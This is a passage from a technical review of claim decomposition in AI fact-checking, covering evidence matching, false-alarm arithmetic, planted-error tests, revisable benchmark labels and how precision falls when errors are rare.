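Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, for claims from Perplexity's search system that contain two or four facts. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy often fell. With retrieved evidence and four facts per claim, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the four fixed prompts. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the weak checker and harder claims.

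*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) tested DyDecomp on other data and found another weakness. DyDecomp produced only 1.7 sub-claims per text on average, apparently because optimising for confidence had taught it to leave most texts whole. On the long BingChat answers, it accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones.

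Their own method rewards both correct verdicts and the quality of the sub-claims, including whether each keeps its necessary qualifiers. The trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 8.1 sub-claims per text, versus 22.9 with FActScore's prompt. Its F1 averaged 71.8 over six tests, compared with 65.5 for FActScore's prompt and 69.8 for VeriScore's. Training on the checker's verdicts alone produced fewer sub-claims and worse results on FELM, whose type of text was not in that training.

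The main comparison shows that some ways of splitting work better than others, but it doesn't include unsplit texts, so it can't show whether splitting is better than not splitting. Hu and colleagues used the same checker on two of the datasets in a similar set-up. On FELM, balanced accuracy was 56.8% without splitting and 56.4% with the trained splitter. On BingChat, it was 52.2% without splitting and 55.5% with the trained splitter. A fair comparison would need both methods in one experiment, but these figures suggest that even trained splitting adds little on answers like these.

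### Matching evidence to each part

Splitting a claim also means working out which evidence belongs to which part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and the researchers checked that each made sense alone. Three doctoral students labelled every sub-claim true, false or unverified. They highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified each label, using articles published within two days of the event.

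Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. The researchers left out the nearly one-third of claims that the dataset labels unverified. In the table, "repeated" evidence means that the full set of article extracts followed every sub-claim, while "matched" evidence means that only the sentences highlighted for a sub-claim followed it. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

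| What the model received | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, repeated evidence | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, matched evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Sub-claims without labels, repeated evidence | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Sub-claims without labels, matched evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |

Only the combination of correct labels and matched evidence clearly beat checking the whole claim at once. The smaller F1 gain with repeated evidence, from 0.564 to 0.587, could be due to chance. The 0.627 score is an upper limit for this set-up, and a working checker is unlikely to reach it, because people had already selected the evidence and judged every part.

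Without the labels, matched evidence lowered F1 to 0.549, slightly below the result for whole claims. Balanced accuracy was slightly higher than for whole claims, so it isn't clear that matching alone hurt, but it didn't help much either.

Two other datasets had neither labels for the sub-claims nor evidence matched to them. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting each claim and repeating the same evidence after every sub-claim lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. Some of the drop may have come from length, because repeating six to ten sources after every sub-claim makes the prompt very long. The prompt also included all the sub-claims together, so this experiment doesn't test answering them separately.

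Akhter and colleagues then replaced the human labels with predicted ones. With Qwen's own labels, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Balanced accuracy with repeated evidence was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. These runs used only the claims behind 240 test sub-claims, so they are only roughly comparable with the 0.627 from the full dataset.

Akhter and colleagues conclude that a labeller that abstains does less damage than one that makes confident mistakes. They also tested a graph neural network, a smaller model that they had trained on tweets and news articles. It labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. The network was worse at labelling overall, with an F1 of 0.46 against Qwen's 0.57, but with matched evidence its labels led to almost the same F1 for whole claims, 0.584 against 0.596.

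The false-alarm formula gives a reason to expect this. If the checker answers "not settled" in half the cases where it would have wrongly rejected a part, *f* falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the share of true four-part claims the checker flags falls from 18.5% to 9.6%. These reductions occur only if the checker doesn't treat "not settled" as "false".

The experiment is weak support for abstaining, because the network's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The network also recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen recognised 31%. A labeller that rarely marks claims as false will raise few false alarms but also find few errors.

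A claim can be labelled true even when one of its parts is false. One of the rumours was a tweet reporting that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The plane was carrying 150 people, so the annotators marked the sub-claim about the number of people false and the other three true. The dataset still labels the whole claim true because the crash was the main point. A rule that requires every part to be true would mislabel this claim. For a report, the separate verdicts are more useful than the overall label because they show that only the number needs correcting.

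### Claims that no set of parts captures

Splitting some claims into separate facts loses part of their meaning. In the French visa example, a checker could confirm both numbers without learning whether Khan's criticism was the cause. The same problem affects comparisons, such as Biden's use of correct figures from different periods, and overall judgements, which also depend on how much weight each fact deserves.

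Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this kind from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model then wrote a new text that presented them in the wrong order. In one example, the true story is that Mike was violent towards Amy, and she later left him and went out with John. The altered version puts her going out with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

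The score was how often a checker rated the correct summary above the altered one, so guessing would score 50%. FActScore's method, running on GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.5%, while the same model scored 64.2% when it read each summary as a whole. Splitting the summaries removed the order of events, which was the only thing wrong in the altered ones. A new method that checks the order of events as well as the facts beat the other piece-by-piece methods by more than 8 points. The altered summaries are artificial, but a research report that lists events in the wrong order could mislead readers in the same way.

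A checker can often ask about cause, order and comparison in separate questions. For example, it could ask "What reason did France give for cancelling the visas?" as well as asking about the numbers. Magomere and colleagues' splitter similarly lists relations such as cause, time and comparison before it divides a sentence. Hu and colleagues' repaired version of the visa example keeps the cause in both sub-claims, which preserves the meaning but makes both sub-claims fail if the cause is wrong.

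A final check of the whole sentence can catch some of the remaining errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that a second check could correct verdicts that combined the right passages wrongly. It could not correct verdicts where an earlier step had picked the wrong entity or property, because the passage it needed was missing. The final check therefore needs the original evidence as well as the verdicts on the parts.

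*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split claim is true whenever all its parts are true.

### Splitting statements and asking questions

Nearly all these results come from splitting a text into statements and judging each one. Hu and colleagues say they didn't test systems that turn sub-claims into questions and look up the answers. Their findings may not apply to a checker that asks a few targeted questions, for three reasons.

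Splitting is meant to cover everything in a text, so the number of sub-claims grows with the text's length. Someone writing questions can ask only about the one or two details most likely to be wrong, which keeps *k* small. An open question can also leave out the doubtful detail, which a sub-claim would repeat. And it can cover something the claim doesn't mention, such as whether two growth rates are for the same period.

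The false-alarm formula still applies if a wrong answer to any question is enough to flag the claim. In DeepVerifier's ablation, the version with targeted questions caught more errors but rejected more right answers, which is consistent with the formula. DecomposeRL did somewhat better than asking for a verdict directly, but only after training on which questions were useful. Neither study compared questions with sub-claims on reports, so neither shows that questions are better for checking them.

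A checker can also use questions only to find evidence, then give a single verdict on the whole claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) does this for claims that contain numbers. It turns each claim into several search queries and merges the results before judging the claim. Putting the relevance scores from different queries on the same scale and ranking passages by their highest score worked better than simply joining the lists. A single verdict avoids the false alarms that add up across separate verdicts, but the checker has to notice a wrong detail while reading all the evidence at once.

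### Tests to run before splitting

A practitioner can try the following tests on a small sample of claims from the same kind of report:

- Count the facts and sentences. A single-fact claim needs one question. For longer passages, start with no more parts than there are sentences, and split further only where one sentence contains several details that could be wrong independently.
- Read the parts without the original. If a reader can't tell whom or what a part is about, add the context but keep the exact statement to be judged separate. If the parts together no longer imply the original claim, write another question about the missing cause, order or comparison.
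- Look for evidence on each part. If the checker can find a passage for each, give it that passage with the part. If it can only attach the same long documents to every part, judging the whole claim is probably safer.
- Run the checker on true claims, both whole and split. If it flags 2 of 50 whole claims but 9 of 50 split ones, splitting has raised the false-alarm rate from 4% to 18%. Do the same with false claims to see whether the extra errors caught justify the extra work.
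- Remove the evidence for one part. The checker should answer "not settled" for that part and leave the other verdicts unchanged. If it rejects the whole claim instead, splitting will turn every failed search into a false alarm.

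## Measuring whether a check catches errors

To measure how well a checker catches errors, a tester can plant known errors among sound claims, without telling the checker which are which, and count how many of each it flags. Results on an ordinary report don't show how good the checker is, because nobody knows which errors it missed.

### Planting the errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for AI models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a reader would need. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Between them, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the study had reported all its measures.

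A test with only one kind of error can miss a weakness like this. The first three examples below are simplified from *DeepFact*, and the last comes from *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks scientific papers.

| Planted error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped sources | Paper A reports one finding and paper B another | Each finding credited to the other paper |
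| Changed number | One resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 |
| Stronger conclusion | Persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores | It was the primary factor |
| Wider scope | "not significant at 20% noise" | "significant at every noise rate" |

A tester can build such a set in four steps:

1. Collect claims from the kind of report the checker will face, and confirm that they are sound. Litvak did not check the original papers for errors, so nobody knows how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments were false alarms.
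2. Change one detail in some of the claims, record the edit, and confirm that the new version is wrong. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, planted faults in database answers that had been right. Testing both versions of an answer shows whether a checker reacts to the fault or would have flagged the answer anyway.
3. Reword some of the sound claims without changing their meaning, so that the checker can't find the errors just by noticing which sentences someone has edited.
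4. Shuffle the claims, and keep the answer key away from the checker and from anyone who adjusts its prompts.

Planted errors may still differ from those that models make by themselves. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that results on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. They sometimes do, as in *HalluPeer*, where Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on false statements planted in peer reviews, then ran it on 1,161 genuine reviews. It caught all 20 errors that annotators had identified in them, but had a false-alarm rate of 22%. A tester should therefore add a sample of natural errors, even if experts take much longer to find these than to plant errors.

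### What to report

Suppose a checker examines 40 planted errors and 160 sound claims, with these made-up results:

| | Contradicted | Supported | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (40) | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound claims (160) | 8 | 132 | 20 |

The checker's recall is 60%, its false-alarm rate is 5%, and it leaves 15% of the claims unsettled. Excluding the unsettled claims from the calculation would raise recall to 80% (24 out of 30), though the checker found the same 24 errors. Counting every unsettled claim as a flag would raise recall to 85% and the false-alarm rate to 17.5%.

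*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, reports two more figures with any score that leaves out unsettled cases. One is the share of cases the tool decided, and the other is the score when every unsettled case is counted as flagged.

Suppose 80% of claims are sound, and a checker catches 60% of the errors and accepts 82.5% of the sound claims. Its accuracy is 78%, which is lower than the 80% scored by a checker that accepts every claim. *VerifierBench* avoids this problem by adding the percentage of errors caught to the percentage of sound claims accepted, then subtracting 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect checker scores 100. The checker in the example scores 60 + 82.5 − 100 = 42.5.

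Cost should be reported separately. If the test costs $60, the checker costs $0.30 per claim, or $2.50 per planted error found. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about four cents per error and Refine.ink, a commercial tool, cost $8.77. But Refine.ink found more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did, so the tool that is cheapest per error isn't always the best one to buy as a second checker.

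### How experts did on hidden errors

Researchers often use experts' labels as the answer key, but experts miss errors too. For *DeepFact*, doctoral students checked claims in research reports on their own specialities, which included public health and control theory. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author, and they chose the reports they felt most confident about. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The students knew that such tests existed and that full payment depended on passing them.

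The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly without AI verdicts. They judged 90.9% correctly after reviewing disagreements between their labels and the verdicts of three successive AI checkers. The paper describes this as four rounds, counting the unaided one.

Both figures depend on an unusual mix of claims. The planned test set had four unsupported claims for each supported one, so always answering "unsupported" would score 80%. The final set had 120 planted errors among 143 hidden claims, which raises that score to 83.9%.

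*DeepFact* doesn't report the experts' results separately for planted errors and sound claims. The totals still limit what those separate results could be, because 60.8% of 143 is 87 right answers and 90.9% is 130.

| | Planted errors caught (of 120) | Sound claims wrongly flagged (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts unaided | 64 to 87 | 0 to 23 |
| After three audits | 107 to 120 | 0 to 13 |
| Always answering "unsupported" | 120 | 23 |

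The unaided experts missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, more than a quarter. Their accuracy was 60.8%, below the 83.9% they would have scored by rejecting every claim. That doesn't make their labels useless, because they were probably more careful with sound claims than someone who rejects everything, but the 60.8% mainly reflects missed errors. In a report where most claims are sound, the same experts might have much higher accuracy while missing just as large a share of the errors.

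The audits clearly helped the experts catch errors they had missed, since the lowest possible number caught afterwards is 20 more than the highest possible number before. But their 90.9% accuracy is only seven points higher than they would have scored by rejecting every claim. They could have reached it while wrongly flagging 13 of the 23 sound claims, so the study is weak evidence about false alarms.

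### Labels that can change

The audits follow a procedure that *DeepFact* calls audit-then-score. The benchmark stores a label for each claim and the reasons for it.

1. A new checker, called the challenger, judges every claim.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another AI agent, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label if the challenger's are stronger.
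4. The researchers score the challenger against the updated labels.

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy of labels on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The main argument for revisable labels is that a checker scored against a fixed answer key full of mistakes loses marks for correct answers. The usual remedy would be to have several experts label each claim, but few people know a report's exact subject well enough. In a pilot, second annotators from slightly different specialities often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy. The three audits took about a third of the total expert time.

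The obvious objection is that labels revised by checkers may come to share the checkers' errors. An auditor only sees disagreements, so an error that the expert and the checker both make stays in the benchmark. *DeepFact* tracks what happened to the hidden claims in an audit whose totals match round 1. Converted to counts, the percentages are:

| Before the audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
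|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, checker wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |

The experts rejected most of the checker's wrong suggestions, so they weren't simply copying it. They corrected none of the 16 shared errors, but a later challenger could still expose some of them.

People can also move towards a model's opinion without noticing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotations from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. This task was much more subjective than checking a date or a trial result. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) attributes the problem to people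 seeing a machine's answer before forming their own view. *DeepFact*'s experts recorded their own verdicts first, so the effect was probably smaller there, but nobody measured it.

The audits may also have biased the benchmark towards DeepFact-Eval, which was the challenger in two of them. SmolAgents was the challenger in round 1, but the other systems, including GPT-Researcher, were never used to challenge labels. The researchers skipped further audits because none of those systems beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, but a weaker checker may still be right about some claims that a stronger one gets wrong.

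*DeepFact* proposes several safeguards:

- Use the hidden claims to detect any decline in the labels.
- Have experts audit the benchmark again once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.
- Publish each version with a log of its changes, and name the version with every score.
- Tell auditors that both the checker and the existing labels contain mistakes, without revealing how good the checker is.

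The researchers also tried changing a label only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed. This raised accuracy by about two points in round 2 and lowered it by 0.7 points, or one claim, in round 3.

The hidden set has only 23 sound claims, so it is much better at detecting labels that have become too lenient than labels that have become too strict. Adding more sound claims would fix this. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends human annotators as a guard against circular evaluation. For a benchmark like *DeepFact*'s, that could mean keeping a set of labels made by people who never see a checker's output, then testing whether the checkers rank in the same order on those labels as on the rest.

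### When errors are rare

A checker's precision depends on how common errors are. If *π* is the share of items that are wrong, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate among sound items, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

In Wan and colleagues' main test, DeepVerifier had a recall of 71.4% and wrongly flagged 20.8% of the correct answers. The version without decomposition had a recall of 47.6% and wrongly flagged 6.25%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, with the version without decomposition in the last column.

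| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Precision | Precision without decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (as in the test) | 333 | 111 | 75% | 87% |
| 10% | 71 | 188 | 28% | 46% |
| 5% | 36 | 198 | 15% | 29% |
| 2% | 14 | 204 | 7% | 13% |

When 5% of the answers are wrong, someone reviewing DeepVerifier's flags would go through about 234 answers to find 36 errors.

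These rates come from whole answers to hard search questions. A single claim from a report may be easier or harder to judge, so the table is only illustrative for reports. The test was also small, so the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from about 12% to 34%. When 5% of answers are wrong, that uncertainty alone would put precision anywhere from 10% to 24%.

This fall in precision occurs in practice. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets in which at least 82% of the items were of the kind it was designed to detect. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% were, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. Lin and colleagues' detector would have raised about 250 false alarms to find its 20 real errors, so only about 7% of its flags would have been right. Kim and colleagues estimate that if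 2% of citations were invented, the best independent tool they tested would have a precision of about 16%.

Choosing risky claims first raises precision because errors make up a larger share of the claims checked. In the earlier example, a report has 360 claims, 18 of them wrong, and the checker picks 40 claims that include 11 of the errors. At DeepVerifier's rates, it would catch about eight of the 11 errors and wrongly flag about six of the 29 sound claims, for a precision of 57%. Checking all 360 claims would catch about 13 errors but wrongly flag 71 sound claims, for a precision of 15%.

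### Comparing methods fairly

Every method should check the same claims with the same underlying model and the same limit on searching, and the tester should report how much searching each one did. Otherwise a method may score higher only because it read more pages. One method should be an unsplit baseline, which searches for evidence on the whole claim and gives one verdict.

The tests should also take place at about the same time. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on their citations in May 2026 and again in September. Its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 15%, which they attributed to changes in the hosted model. Opus led Claude Sonnet 4.6 in F1 in May but trailed it in September by 0.3 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

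Small test sets give imprecise estimates of a checker's accuracy. If a checker catches 28 of 40 planted errors, its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If it catches 140 of 200, its recall is the same, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The version of DeepVerifier without retrieval raised no false alarms on 48 correct answers, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

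Claims from the same report often share sources and mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated claims. *DeepFact* accounts for this by resampling whole reports. A program draws 15 reports at random from the 15 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two methods for those reports. It repeats this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% confidence interval. For the improvement in the experts' labels from round 2 to round 3, the interval was 1.4 to 7.9 points.

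Testers should publish the verdict on each claim as well as the totals, because the same totals can be strong or weak evidence that one version of a check is better than another. DeepVerifier caught 30 wrong answers with decomposition and 20 without it. If the 30 included all 20, a difference this one-sided would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the full version caught 16 that the other missed, and the other caught six that the full version missed, the figure would be about 5%.

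A test is also more trustworthy when the tester settles the rules before collecting the results. Venkat and Anjali found that a score for deciding which database answers to show users worked poorly on one set of questions, and they used the results to design a new rule. They then fixed the rule, its thresholds and their hypotheses before generating any answers to a second set. On that set, the new rule withheld 8.8% of the right answers, compared with 49.0% for the old score. Someone who keeps adjusting a checker's prompt on the same planted errors likewise needs a second set to test it on.

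### Testing what the questions add

The experiments on DeepVerifier can't show what its questions add, because they removed the questions only together with other steps. A cleaner test would give every version the same claims, the same note on what looks suspicious about each, and the same search limit. Only the use of the questions would vary:

| Version | What the checker searches for | How it reaches a verdict |
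|---|---|---|
| A | The claim | Judges the whole claim against the passages |
| B | The questions | Judges the whole claim against the passages |
| C | The claim | Answers the questions from the passages without seeing the claim, then compares |
| D | The questions | Answers the questions from the passages without seeing the claim, then compares |

If B beats A, the questions help find evidence. If C beats A, they help the checker read it. D shows whether the two effects add up.

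A fifth version should follow the same steps as D but ask the same number of generic questions, such as "What do reliable sources report about this subject?" If it does as well as D, the benefit comes from the extra steps and not from aiming questions at a particular weakness.

With 200 planted errors and 200 sound claims, the test could detect a difference in recall of about ten percentage points or more, depending on how often the versions disagree. Detecting smaller differences would require more claims. The tester should decide beforehand how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each extra error caught, because version D could easily do better on one measure and worse on the other.
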